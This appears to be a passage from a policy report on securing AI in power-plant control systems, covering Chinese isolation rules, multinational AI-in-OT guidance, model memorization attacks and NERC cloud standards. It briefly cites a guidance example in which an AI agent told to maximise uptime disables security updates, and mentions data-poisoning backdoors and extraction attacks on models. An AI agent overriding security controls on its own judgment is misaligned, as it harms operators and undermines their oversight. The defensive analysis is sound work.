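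Physical plausibility checks cost less because they use readings the company already has. The simplest one looks for exact repeats, since real vibration varies a little from one reading to the next. If the historian stored one reading a minute, Stuxnet's 21-second loop would appear as the same seven values every seven minutes. A longer recording or added noise would defeat this check, and a historian that discards small changes to save space might hide the pattern.

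Other checks compare physically related quantities. A bearing usually runs hotter at full load than at a quarter of it, so a temperature that stays flat while output falls is suspicious. Stuxnet's pressure attack would have been hard to catch this way because it waited for steady operation and replayed many signals together, so the signals would have agreed with one another. The comparison is much stronger when one of the measurements comes from an instrument the controller has no access to, such as the grid operator's own meter. These checks also raise false alarms when a sensor wears out, and somebody has to investigate those alarms.

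Controls on removable media address how malware gets in, and the company needs them with or without AI. The Japanese case suggests that written rules are not enough, since the army already banned personal drives and required scans. It now plans to record where each drive came from and make sure staff scan it at every use. Japan's government also announced a survey of USB use in all local governments, according to TechNews' *隨身碟藏中國病毒，日本啟動全國自治體大調查* (2026). Computers can enforce such rules more reliably than people, for example by refusing any drive without a recent scan record. A simple list of approved drives would not have helped the army, because somebody had put the infected drive on the list.

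Maintenance laptops need the same treatment. The company can keep its own laptops on site and lend them to contractors, who then have no reason to connect theirs. Contractors still have to bring in project files, however. The earliest version of Stuxnet travelled in such files, and scanners at the time did not detect it. Comparing each new file with the previous version would be a better check, but it requires an engineer who understands both versions.

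If a model only advises maintenance planners, it is probably enough to strictly control removable media, search the sensor data for repeated values and check readings weekly with a handheld meter. A model that operates equipment directly also needs permanent independent sensors that can shut the machine down without going through the model or the controller.

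## China's isolation rules for power control systems

Chinese law requires power companies to separate the networks that control their equipment from their office networks. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, sets out this requirement in its *Provisions on the Security Protection of Power Monitoring Systems*, in force since 1 January 2025. The Provisions do not mention AI, but they classify software by what it does, which largely determines where an AI model can run. Companies are still fairly free to choose where to train it.

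Article 36 covers computer systems that monitor and control the production and supply of electricity, along with their networks. Its examples include plant monitoring, generator speed control, battery storage, market trading and virtual power plants, which coordinate many small sources and users of power as if they were one plant. The 2014 version listed typical systems by name. According to the NDRC's notes on the draft revision, the growth of renewable energy had brought new kinds of business and new risks, and the new text describes functions instead of listing systems. An AI tool that performs one of these functions therefore falls under the rules, even though no article names it.

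### Four zones and a one-way boundary

Article 4 divides a company's systems into a production control area and a management information area, each with two zones. Article 5 assigns software to the zones. The examples in the last column are inferences from its definitions.

| Area | Zone | What belongs there | Likely example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production control | I | Real-time monitoring and control of power equipment | Generator controllers |
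| Production control | II | Software that works closely with Zone I and strongly affects supply, but does not control equipment directly | The historian |
| Management information | III | Operational command, analysis and decisions related to production | A failure predictor for maintenance planners |
| Management information | IV | Everything else | Office administration |

These are minimum levels. Under Article 7 a company may put less sensitive software in a more protected zone.

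The production control area must have its own network, with separate equipment and dedicated channels, physically isolated from the company's other data networks and from public ones (Article 8). Where this area meets the management information area, between Zones II and III, Article 9 requires a one-way isolation device made for the power industry. A less strict barrier, a firewall or equivalent, is enough between Zones I and II and between Zones III and IV (Article 10).

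No ordinary network service may cross that barrier (Article 15). The Provisions don't list these services, but they presumably include email, web pages and remote login. An engineer in the office could receive a file of readings from the historian but couldn't log in to the historian itself. Article 13 also bans products with wireless functions from the production control area and requires companies to control what people plug in. It does not ban USB drives, so malware could still enter on one, as Stuxnet probably did, if a company enforces its own controls badly.

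Article 9 doesn't specify which way data must flow through the one-way devices, and other articles suggest that it may cross the boundary in both directions. Some equipment, such as a remote solar farm, communicates over public or wireless networks. The company has to connect this equipment through a buffer called a secure access area, which also sits behind one-way devices. Under Article 14, software in this buffer forwards measurements coming in and control commands going out, so the boundary needs at least one device for each direction.

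The Chinese arrangement is therefore looser than the US nuclear guidance, which lets data leave the most protected layer but not enter it. Two one-way devices pointing in opposite directions make a two-way path, though a much narrower one than a normal connection. How well the arrangement keeps attackers out depends on what the inward device accepts.

The production control area is not strictly air-gapped. Under Article 36, it includes the wide-area networks that link power plants to the dispatch centres that balance the grid. Article 11 requires encryption and authentication where a site joins these networks. That should stop an outsider from impersonating a control centre, but an infected plant would still be connected to other parts of the system.

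### Suppliers, inspections and fines

Article 22 requires operators to write security duties into their contracts. A supplier must guarantee that its product contains no malicious programs or known flaws, and remains responsible for it throughout its working life. If a flaw appears later, the supplier must fix it immediately and tell the operator. It must also report major flaws to the National Energy Administration (NEA), which regulates the sector.

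The one-way devices and encryption equipment that operators buy must have passed tests organised by an industry committee (Article 26). The national dispatch centre leads the committee, and China Southern Power Grid, one of the country's two main grid companies, takes part. A common set of approved devices saves each utility from evaluating its own, but a flaw in one popular device could weaken many companies' boundaries at once.

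The fines for failing to separate zones are small. Regulators first order the company to correct the problem and give it a warning. If it refuses, or if the failure causes harm, Article 31 sets a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or 100,000 to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for critical infrastructure. The responsible manager can also face a fine of up to 100,000 yuan.

Article 33 is a stronger threat than the fines because it lets a dispatch centre that finds a serious security risk disconnect a plant's data network or take its power equipment off the grid. A 600-megawatt unit selling electricity at an assumed 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour earns 240,000 yuan an hour at full output, so a little over four hours offline would cost more than the largest fine on the company.

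### Where the generator model could be trained

The Provisions contain no rule on training models, so their application here to the power company's failure predictor is an inference. Controllers collect the sensor readings in Zone I, and the historian that stores them probably belongs in Zone II. The company could train the model in one of three places.

The company could train the model inside the production control area, which would protect secrecy better than the other options because the readings would stay there. But this is also the least safe option for the plant, because staff would have to install and keep updating all the training equipment and software on a network that only a firewall separates from the generator controls. Article 16 forbids products with known flaws that nobody has effectively fixed. Article 22 is also hard to meet, because the volunteers who maintain a free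 Python package will not sign a contract guaranteeing it. The company might have to buy the software from a supplier willing to guarantee all of it.

Training in Zone III is easier and safer for the plant, because the historian only sends out copies of its readings through a one-way device. The Provisions do not require Zone III to be offline, since the physical separation in Article 8 applies only to production control. The company could still choose to air-gap its training network there.

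The third possibility is a cloud service. Once the readings have left the production control area, the Provisions do not forbid the company from sending them to rented computers, although separate rules on energy data may restrict this.

The finished predictor may never have to return to the control area. Maintenance planners use its risk scores, which fits Article 5's description of Zone III, so it can run there on the readings the historian sends out. When a score is high, a planner writes a work order, and no file goes back across the boundary.

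A model that adjusts the generator, by contrast, would belong in Zone I, where real-time control takes place. *AI赋能电力 如何更好守住万家灯火* (卢, 2026) describes a system of roughly this type at the Pingwei power plant in Anhui province. It manages exhaust gas cleaning, including ammonia injection, with up to 99% of control automatic. The article doesn't describe the plant's network, but software that operates plant equipment this way would probably have to run in the production control area.

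To get there, a model trained in Zone III would have to pass through an inward one-way device or travel on a disk that the company's controls permit. The industry committee's technical specifications determine whether an approved device would accept a file of weights. The company's security department and the dispatch centre must also approve a security plan for a new system, and the department must check the result before the system starts work (Article 20). The company must also harden the system, for example by turning off unneeded functions.

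None of these steps specifically tests the weights. The supplier's guarantee against malicious programs clearly covers code hidden in a pickle file, but it may not cover a backdoor the model learned from poisoned data. A supplier who didn't know about such a backdoor could also sign the guarantee in good faith.

### Separate rules for energy data

The NEA's data security measures took effect on 1 July 2026 and will run for five years, according to SESEC's *China Releases Trial Measures on Data Security Management in the Energy Sector*. An English text appears in gmt8press' *National Energy Administration* (2025). The measures classify energy data as general, important or core. Data is important if leaking or altering it could directly harm national security, the economy or public safety, and core if its misuse could affect political security. Data that affects only the company is normally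 general.

Article 19 of the measures lets companies process important data on cloud services that have passed a security assessment. This is the clearest evidence that Chinese rules do not require isolated training, even for fairly sensitive records. Networks that hold important data must meet at least level three of China's network protection scheme, and companies must assess their risks every year. Sending this data abroad requires a separate government assessment.

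It is hard to tell which level the generator readings belong to. One machine's bearing temperatures matter mainly to its owner, but under the measures the level also depends on accuracy and scale, so years of detailed readings from a whole region's plants might count as important. If a company can't easily protect different levels separately, it has to protect everything at the strictest level (Article 26). A few network diagrams left among the maintenance records could therefore raise the requirements for the whole training set, which is another reason to remove them first.

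The measures define data as any electronic or other record of information, so a file of weights trained on plant readings probably counts, though they don't explain how to classify one. Under Article 20, a contractor that builds and runs a system handling important data may not use the data collected or generated in that work for any other purpose, and must deal with it or delete it afterwards as agreed. A vendor that used one utility's readings to improve its product for other customers would seem to be in breach.

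中国能源报 (2025), a Chinese energy newspaper, describes the kind of attack these measures are meant to prevent. Attackers used engineering documents leaked from a coal- or gas-fired plant to build their tools, then attacked several power stations, causing a widespread regional blackout. The newspaper presents this as a real case but names no plant, region or date, so it is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen.

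### Government pressure to adopt AI

Other policies push the same companies to use AI quickly. The NDRC and National Energy Administration's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025) calls for at least five specialised large models in deep use across power grids, generation, coal, and oil and gas by 2027. It also calls for at least ten demonstration projects and 100 technical standards. The uses it lists for coal- and gas-fired plants include monitoring generators, warning of failures and predicting how long equipment will last, which is almost exactly what the power company's model does.

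The policy calls for energy companies to both rent and build computing power, which is compatible with the Provisions so long as the rented machines stay outside the production control area. Some of its other aims are harder to reconcile with the Provisions. For example, it calls for AI agents that look after power equipment and can sense, decide and act on their own. An agent that only recommends repairs can stay in Zone III, but one that acts directly on equipment would have to move behind the one-way boundary, along with all the software it needs. The policy gives no guidance on how to do this.

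In April 2026, the NDRC, National Energy Administration, MIIT and National Data Bureau issued a further plan, the *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026). According to the energy newspaper's *人工智能与能源加速“双向奔赴”* (2026), the plan aims for an initial system for jointly building and sharing energy datasets by 2027, and better use of energy companies' computing power. It also provides for an AI testing platform and for conditions that AI technology must meet before energy companies use it. In its summary, the newspaper mentions no rule about where companies train their models. If China decided to require isolated training, these entry conditions would be a natural place for the requirement.

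The government does not favour in-house development either. In a 2026 notice, the National Energy Administration listed 51 priority uses of AI and invited energy companies to run pilot projects with outside AI suppliers. Progress seems fast. Seetao's *China's first annual report on AI integration in the energy sector* (2026) reports that several specialised large models were already in use by May 2026.

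Data sharing is growing as well. In August 2026, China Southern Power Grid let generating companies and research institutes try out more than 100 datasets on grid operation, renewable energy and equipment, 卢 reports. Gansu province's power investment group trained a model on more than 20 years of data from 53 wind, solar, hydro and thermal plants. Pooling data from many plants eases the shortage of failure records, but a single theft could expose all 53 plants.

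### China Southern Power Grid's own models

China Southern Power Grid has built several AI systems under its own name, including one that forecasts electricity demand and one that solves electricity-market calculations. Its research institute has also developed Yuli (驭理), a platform for power research. According to the energy newspaper's May 2026 account, Yuli brings together a knowledge base, datasets, laboratory equipment and computing power that researchers previously had to find in separate systems. Its main component is an AI agent that plans a study, runs the tools and reviews its own results. Researchers have used Yuli to study new insulating materials and equipment ageing.

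According to the account, the institute developed Yuli itself and the agent far outperforms general-purpose models, but no scores are given. "Self-developed" establishes little beyond who built the platform, because the account omits which base model the agent uses, where the institute trained it, and whether the computers have an internet connection.

The law probably does not require Yuli to be isolated. A research platform neither monitors nor controls the grid, so the Provisions would apply only if the institute connected it to systems that do. Any isolation would be the company's choice or a consequence of the data it holds. Dispatchers rely on demand forecasts to run the grid, so the demand forecaster's links to the production control area have to go through one-way devices, but the company can train the model outside that area.

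Isolation does not make a forecast correct, and grid companies check forecasts separately. According to 卢, staff at State Grid's dispatch centre in Sichuan compare each AI forecast with the results of other algorithms, the model's recent record and past days with similar weather. An independent system must also cross-check the most important results for trading and dispatch. This second check could reveal tampering with the model if the independent system doesn't rely on the same training data or false readings.

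## Guidance from nine agencies on AI in industrial control

In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology (OT). The agencies come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They state in a disclaimer that all actions taken under the document "are voluntary", whereas China's rules for power control systems are binding but do not mention AI. The agencies advise operators to keep control of their data and to separate AI systems from plant controls, but they do not ask for an air gap or in-house development.

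### Buying, customising or building a model

The agencies say an operator can buy a finished AI system, work with a vendor to adapt one, or build its own. They tell operators to weigh the trade-offs but spell out few of them. The main one they give is that building in-house "enables complete control over its design and implementation". That overstates the control a company would have if it still imported most of its software. The agencies also suggest checking first whether an established non-AI tool would do the job. For the generators, that might be a fixed vibration limit and regular inspections.

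Most of the remaining advice applies wherever the computers are. The table's last column gives examples, inferred from the guidance, of connected systems that would probably satisfy it.

| Subject | What the agencies advise | A connected system that would probably comply |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Know where it is, keep it under the organisation's control, and manage who can view or change it | The company's own cloud account with narrow permissions |
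| Outside hosts | Avoid sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially models that others host | A cloud model that receives only harmless readings |
| Vendors | Ask whether the product can run on-premises or without continuous internet access | A product that runs at the plant and goes online once a week |
| Cloud contracts | Set out who is responsible for AI security, access controls, audits and incidents | Any cloud service with such a contract |
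| Links to OT | Push data out without giving the AI system lasting access | A server on the office network that receives data from the plant |

The agencies don't define "control", and it is debatable whether a company controls data on a cloud provider's machines. They evidently accept cloud services for some purposes, since they give advice on cloud contracts, but they warn that a foreign supplier's government may require it to act against the customer's interests.

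The advice on vendors is probably the most useful part for a small utility, which will buy more AI than it builds. Some OT devices now come with AI that may need an internet connection to work, so a utility could open a new route into its plant just by replacing a controller. The agencies recommend contracts that disclose a product's AI features and where the vendor hosts the models. They also want operators to be able to switch AI features off and to decide whether a vendor may train on their data. These terms are much easier to get before the purchase.

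### Pushing data out of the plant

The agencies prefer a push arrangement, in which a program on the plant side sends data out and the AI server only receives it. If the server instead logged in to the historian whenever it needed new readings, it would require a permanent account and an open route into the plant, and an intruder who took over the server could use both. For transfers to business networks, the agencies recommend one-way methods and a staging buffer that records what passes through.

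The agencies also suggest sending summaries instead of raw data. A sensor that records vibration once a minute produces 1,440 readings a day, which the company could reduce to an average, a maximum and a measure of variation. A thief would learn less from the summary, but the model might miss short bursts of vibration that come before a failure. The company can train one version of the model on raw data and another on summaries, then compare them.

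In its summary of the guidance, NSA (2025) recommends pushing data to a separate AI system "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the operator. Pushing data protects the plant from the AI system but does much less to protect the data, which is then on a second network that may be online. An operator who follows this advice could still expose all of that data through one careless sharing link, as Microsoft did.

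The arrangement suits the failure predictor but not a model that adjusts a generator, because that model has to send commands back in. The agencies advise keeping a person involved when such models are used, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

### Engineering data and short-lived readings

The agencies divide the OT data that most needs protection into two kinds. Engineering configuration data, such as network diagrams, equipment inventories, logic diagrams and safety information, has "enduring value" to an attacker. Ephemeral data consists of process measurements such as voltage, temperature, pressure and flow. These measurements can reveal trade secrets and patterns of activity, and the agencies warn that they may persist in a trained model.

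The added risk of training a model on a data historian's readings is that the company might send the model file to a vendor for troubleshooting or share it with another utility, neither of which it would do with ten years of raw readings. Training doesn't by itself make the readings last longer, because the historian already keeps them for years.

### Recovering readings and text from a model

*Uncovering Memorization in Time-Series Imputation Models* (Taleb, Laurent and Gazeau, 2026) tests how much a model reveals about the electricity readings it was trained on. Two of the three researchers work for EDF, the French power company. They trained models to fill gaps in a month of half-hourly readings from London homes, then attacked the models using only queries.

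The first attack tests whether a particular home's readings were in the training data. The attacker, who must already have those readings, deletes one day, has the model fill it in, and gives the same task to a reference model trained on other data. If the target model does much better, it was probably trained on that home's readings. Against models pretrained on public data and fine-tuned on private readings, the attack identified 72% to 75% of the private series while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. It identified only 19% to 26% when the models were trained on private data alone.

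In the second attack, the researchers hid 12 hours of readings and used the model's reconstruction to work out when consumption had peaked. This method correctly identified 87% to 92% of the half-hours at or near a real peak for homes in the training data, compared with 48% to 57% when otherwise identical models were trained on other homes. The difference comes from what the models retained about specific homes, which supports the agencies' warning.

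These figures overstate the average risk, because the researchers tried the second attack only on homes that the first had already exposed. The attack also recovered the timing of peaks but not exact values, and the attacker needed the rest of the month's readings. The generator predictor returns a risk score rather than filling in missing readings, so the attack would not work on it directly. Someone who stole the file could still learn from it. If the predictor uses decision trees, the file contains the thresholds it learned, such as the vibration level above which this company's machines tend to fail.

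Language models can reveal exact text from their training data. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models, repeating each value between one and 50 times. They then gave each model the words that came before a value and checked whether it produced the value. A Llama model with 1 billion weights revealed 16% of the values repeated five times, 64% of those repeated ten times and 95% of those repeated 20 times. One of Google's Gemma models revealed almost nothing at ten repetitions but 62% at 50.

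The models' training included listing personal details, which may have made them more likely to reveal such values. Larger models may also behave differently. But repetition is common in maintenance records, where the same controller address or alarm setting could easily appear in 20 work orders, so removing repeated values before training is a low-effort precaution.

Differentially private training, which limits each record's influence on the weights and adds random noise, stopped the leak in all 9,600 test attempts. But it also lowered the Llama model's accuracy from 79% to 47% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Few operators would accept that loss in a model that reads fault reports.

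### How to classify an exported model

The agencies do not explain how to classify a model file. The safest rule is to give the file the same classification as the most sensitive data used to train it, and to lower the classification only for a good reason. A predictor trained on sensor readings then needs the same protection as the readings. A language model fine-tuned on work orders with attached drawings counts as engineering data, even if it only sorts notes by fault type.

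An unmodified open-weight model needs no such protection, because anyone can download it. Fine-tuning often leaves the base model unchanged and stores what the model learned in a small file of added weights. Noor and colleagues trained their models this way, so the planted values must have come from the added weights. That small file is therefore the part that needs protection, though an engineer might mistake it for a harmless settings file.

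The rule adds little burden when the model goes to a plant server that already has access to the same data. It matters more when the company wants to share the model or run it on a connected office network, where anyone who can query it can try to extract data. Staff could lower the classification after removing sensitive records and retraining. They should also try to extract specific values, because Noor and colleagues found that common statistical measures of memorisation poorly predicted which values would leak. A failed extraction attempt is only weak evidence of safety, since a better attack might succeed.

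### Invented answers, unexplained scores and lost skills

Several of the risks the agencies list involve no attacker, and isolation does little to reduce most of them. Language models sometimes produce plausible but false answers, and an air gap doesn't prevent this. It may happen more often in an isolated system if the operator has to use a smaller model. CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

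Isolation also does not solve the problem of unexplained outputs. A planner who sees a high risk score without a reason can't easily tell a worn bearing from a faulty sensor. The agencies recommend tools that explain individual outputs, but say it is an open question whether these tools are adequate for OT. In-house development helps more than isolation does, because the company's staff can choose a simple model and look up the training records behind a strange score. An air gap can make the investigation harder, since an outside specialist cannot log in.

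Operators who rely on AI may gradually lose the ability to work without it. The agencies suggest training staff to check its output against other sensors or their own senses. The weekly check with a handheld vibration meter, which helps guard against falsified readings, would also give staff this practice.

Many operators have limited capacity to run their systems manually. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) reports a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The figure covers manual operation in general, so it doesn't show that AI caused the weakness.

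Running a model locally reduces dependence on outside connections. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators to be able to isolate vital OT from other networks for three months while maintaining critical services. A model inside the isolated network could keep working during that time, while a cloud model would lose its data on the first day. But staff who know the model will keep working through an outage have less reason to practise without it.

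### Drift and slower retraining

Isolation can make drift worse. If the power company fits a new type of bearing that normally vibrates more, a model trained on the old type may treat healthy machines as failing. A company that retrains once a year will wait six months on average after such a change for an updated model, compared with about two weeks for one that retrains monthly.

The agencies advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real failures. Failures are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. The company's ten years of records contain 1,200 generator-days that preceded a failure and about 97,000 that did not. If the model raises an alarm on 90% of the first group and 1% of the second, it produces 1,080 correct alarms and about 970 false ones. If drift raises the false-alarm rate to 3%, there are about 2,900 false alarms,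 so nearly three in four alarms are wrong and planners would soon stop paying attention to them.

Retraining more often helps less than you would expect from these numbers. The company has about four failures a year, so most monthly rounds would add no new failure examples. Staff also can't label the latest 30 days, because they don't yet know whether a failure will follow. It makes more sense to retrain after a major repair or when false alarms increase than on a fixed monthly schedule.

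An air gap need not delay retraining much. Retraining requires new plant data, which a one-way link can deliver, but no new software. Only the new model has to leave the training network. Delays arise mainly when companies combine retraining with a full software update because both involve paperwork. Until a new model is ready, the company can follow the agencies' advice to set a performance threshold and return to a system without AI if the model falls below it. For the generators, that means the fixed-limit alarms and the old maintenance schedule.

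A document assistant will also keep quoting an old procedure until someone carries the revised one into the isolated network. The company should make that transfer part of issuing the revision.

### Late security updates

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), joint advice published in July on isolating vital systems, calls physical isolation "the most effective form of protection" for vital OT. It also warns that isolated systems fall behind on security patches, are harder to monitor from outside, and face a greater risk from infected removable media. The machines that scan those media may also miss updates.

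Outdated malware scanners are the most serious of these problems for a training network that receives dozens of deliveries a year. They are also the easiest to fix, because the staging area is outside the air gap and can receive new malware signatures every day.

Missing patches are usually tolerable while remote attackers can't reach the network, but they become much more dangerous if the company reconnects it. For example, somebody might connect a training server that hasn't been updated for 18 months to the internet for a weekend to download a large model. Remote attackers could then exploit any flaw published in those 18 months that affects the server. The company should update the server from physical media before connecting it or, better, download the model in the staging area instead.

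The July advice also distinguishes physical separation, which means sharing no active equipment with other networks, from isolation, which is the ability to disconnect and keep operating. A training network that uses the office's login servers, storage or clock signals isn't physically separate, and it may stop working when staff disconnect it. Regularly testing the disconnection is the surest way to find these hidden dependencies.

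### Guidance issued in 2026

The newer guidance is stricter about AI agents but still doesn't require isolated development. Six of the nine agencies issued it on 30 April, according to NSA (2026), and it concerns office IT more than plant controls. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. In one of their examples, an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots. On an isolated network, where updates are rare, staff might take months to notice.

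NIST is also planning guidance. In April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposed a version of NIST's AI risk framework for critical infrastructure, covering both OT and industrial control systems. A concept note is an early step, and NIST's frameworks are normally voluntary.

Voluntary advice can still have legal consequences. In May, CISA launched its CI Fortify programme, which tells operators to plan for a crisis in which they can't rely on the internet or their vendors. *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the programme is not binding but predicts that it will influence regulators, insurance disputes and lawsuits after an incident. The December 2025 guidance could have a similar effect. If an AI product failed when a plant lost its internet connection, an insurer could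 reasonably ask whether the company had ever checked that the product worked offline.

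## North American grid standards and cloud services

Larger power companies in North America must also follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) cybersecurity standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. The standards don't ban cloud services, but they have kept most of the important control systems out of the cloud because NERC wrote them for companies that own and manage their computers. NERC is now drafting a second series that would permit cloud services, which would move the rules further from requiring isolated development.

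### Which systems the standards cover

The standards apply to the bulk electric system, roughly the power plants and high-voltage lines that supply whole regions, but not to local distribution. FERC approved the first eight standards in January 2008 and the present three impact tiers for systems in November 2013. High-impact systems include those at large control centres. Medium-impact systems include those at smaller control centres, large substations and large power plants. The rest are low impact. FERC notes that most of the requirements apply to the upper two tiers.

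Before ranking a system, a company has to decide whether it counts. A system counts if losing, degrading or misusing it would harm the grid within 15 minutes of when it is needed. A relay that disconnects a damaged line may do nothing for a year, but it counts because its failure when needed would harm the grid almost at once. A payroll server does not count because losing it would not have that effect. Having a backup does not exempt a system. According to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), a vendor's summary of the new drafts, NERC proposes to keep both the 15-minute limit and the rule about backups.

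Many requirements also apply to equipment that shares a protected network with a covered system or controls access to it. Safety systems at US nuclear plants fall under the nuclear rule instead.

The upper tiers cover less of the grid than they used to. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) reports that most operational technology on the grid is now low impact or falls below the standards' threshold. An attacker who compromised many small sites at once could still cause a large disturbance. NERC drafted a revised standard, CIP-003-11, to address this risk. According to the Federal Register (2026), it adds controls to authenticate remote users of low-impact systems, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious communications.

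### Separate rules for sensitive information

The standards protect information separately because the 15-minute test for covered systems doesn't suit documents. BES Cyber System Information (BCSI) is information about a covered system that someone could use to gain unauthorised access or otherwise threaten its security. *BCSI in the Cloud* (Faulhefer, 2026) lists network diagrams, firewall rules, internet addresses and access lists as examples, but a device's model number alone would not qualify. The formal protections apply only to information about high- and medium-impact systems.

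Until 2024, the access rules covered where companies stored this information, and a company could hardly show an auditor that it controlled a room in a cloud provider's data centre. Two revised standards, CIP-004-7 and CIP-011-3, took effect on 1 January 2024 and shifted the focus to who can obtain and use the information. A company may now store encrypted files with a cloud provider if it keeps the keys, authorises each person's access based on need, and reviews that access at least once every 15 months. NERC (2024) confirms in its cloud project charter that the revisions allow cloud storage.

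Few companies have tried it. Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* attributes their reluctance to a lack of solid guidance, especially on the records a software provider would have to produce. Auditors are likely to give the subject more attention. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter September 2026* (2026) announced a proposal to retire the 2019 audit guide on BCSI as outdated, and Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan* reports that the 2027 oversight priorities pair BCSI with cloud security.

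Training a model is harder to fit into these rules than storing files, because training normally requires decrypted data. Faulhefer warns that a provider able to decrypt a company's data probably has access to it in practice. The company could argue that it never gave the provider's staff the means to read its data, or it could rent processors that keep data encrypted in memory. If neither satisfies the auditor, the company can train on its own machines, whether or not they are online.

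### Why control systems have stayed out of the cloud

A company with a medium-impact control system has to identify its devices, protect the network around them, restrict entry to the rooms that hold them, and record their software and settings. It can do all of this for a server in its own building. A cloud provider, however, may move a program from one machine to another, and some services never assign the customer a particular machine. Folkerth (2026), in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Update*, concludes that standards written for devices cannot be applied to such services. Folkerth is on the team drafting the new series of standards, but the slides give personal views.

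Proving compliance is a bigger obstacle to cloud use than definitions are. Energy Central's *What cloud risks does CIP need to address* counts more than 100 requirements and parts of requirements for high- and medium-impact systems, and argues that cloud providers can't supply the evidence of compliance with them. It concludes that most cloud use by these systems is impossible today, even though no rule forbids it. Low-impact control centres can already use the cloud.

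A company can move into the medium-impact category unexpectedly as it grows. Folkerth reports that some smaller firms that run their generation control centres in the cloud are now crossing the category's threshold of 1,500 megawatts. A centre that controls 14 generators of 100 megawatts each is below the threshold, but connecting a fifteenth brings the whole centre under requirements that its cloud provider probably can't help it meet.

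Companies can violate the CIP standards through supporting software too. FERC's auditors found companies using cloud services for electronic and physical access control without making sure the services complied, according to JD Supra's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*. A plant that keeps its turbine controls on its own servers could still break the rules by using a noncompliant online system for staff badges.

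### When the generator model falls under the standards

NERC's standards don't sort AI projects into parts, so the following classification is an inference from the definitions. It assumes that at least one of the power company's plants is medium impact.

| Part of the project | Probably outside the rules described above | Probably covered |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Vibration and temperature readings | Network diagrams and controller addresses from the medium-impact plant |
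| Training computers | A separate network that receives readings over a one-way link | Servers on the same protected network as the plant's controls |
| Model file | A predictor trained only on readings | A language model that can reproduce sensitive details from work orders |
| Running model | A 30-day forecast for maintenance planners | A model that adjusts or shuts down generators |

Most sensor readings probably aren't BCSI, because they would not help anyone log in to a controller. If the company removes drawings and addresses from the maintenance records before training, it can probably keep both the dataset and the model file outside the information rules. Otherwise, a language model fine-tuned on those records may count as BCSI.

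The training computers easily fail the 15-minute test because the grid doesn't depend on them, but their location can still bring them under the standards. If staff install a training server on the protected control network to be near the historian, many of that network's rules will also apply to the server. Sending the readings out and training elsewhere is easier under the present standards, as it is under China's. The company could then train on an isolated network, an ordinary server or, for readings that aren't BCSI, a public cloud.

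The running predictor also fails the test, because its errors take days or weeks to matter. A model that shuts down a generator by itself would pass if losing that generator could harm the grid. The independent vibration alarms would not exempt the model, because redundancy does not affect the result.

Models that advise control-room staff are difficult to classify. Suppose a model recommends which line to switch off during an emergency, and the operator has two minutes to decide. The operator could reject bad advice but might not have time to check it, so a cautious company would treat the model as covered by the standards.

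Once a model is covered, the company has to track changes to it against a baseline of the system's software and settings, which CIP-010 requires it to record. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) warns that a vendor's update can change an AI tool's behaviour without altering that baseline. The same could happen when the company retrains its own model, if the weights are in a data file that the baseline doesn't list. Recording a hash of the weights at each release would be an easy way to detect the change.

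### The proposed 100-series

NERC's Standards Committee accepted the first request for Project 2023-09, on third-party cloud services, in December 2023. According to Folkerth's slides, the drafting team spent the first eight months of 2025 trying to fit the cloud into the existing standards and cover the remaining issues in one new standard, CIP-016. This approach required too many changes, and CIP-016 would have been huge. At its first in-person meeting in August 2025, the team decided to leave the old standards nearly untouched and write a parallel series, numbered from 100.

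The project's December 2025 white paper drew 45 sets of comments, most of them positive, representing about 85 companies. Some commenters asked for field trials before final approval. Many worried about keeping two series of standards indefinitely and wanted a plan for retiring the old one. In January 2026 the NERC roadmap recommended raising the project from medium to high priority, and NERC did so.

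In July 2026 the team posted informal drafts of four standards, on identifying covered systems, governance, system protection and supply chains. The drafts apply the 15-minute test to services as well as systems, wherever they run. They also set objectives rather than methods. For example, a company might have to authorise, control and monitor access but could choose how. It would explain its choices in a system security plan, which a senior manager or a delegate would have to approve at least every 15 months. The plan would also divide responsibilities between the company and its cloud provider.

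Companies could choose the old or new series of standards for each system, but any covered system with a cloud component would have to use the new series. HSI gives the example of a company that keeps its grid control software under the old standards and puts a cloud-hosted historian under the new ones.

The team had aimed to hold a first ballot in September 2026 but seems not to have done so by early December. In its August summary, HSI expected balloting later in the year, and Faulhefer was still calling the series "proposed" on 25 November. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) lists the end of 2027 as the project's target completion date. The series would also need regulatory approval, so companies probably can't rely on it before 2028. An Energy Central commentary from November 2025 said the team would probably never finish. The July drafts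 make that seem less likely, although they did not include the standard for cloud-specific problems.

### The security case for cloud services

Supporters of the new series argue that the present rules make the grid less secure by denying companies good tools. NERC's *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services* says that cloud-based security products can detect attacks better, connect evidence from more sources and speed up recovery. A cloud service can also keep copies of a system in distant places and give staff somewhere to test patches before installing them at the plant.

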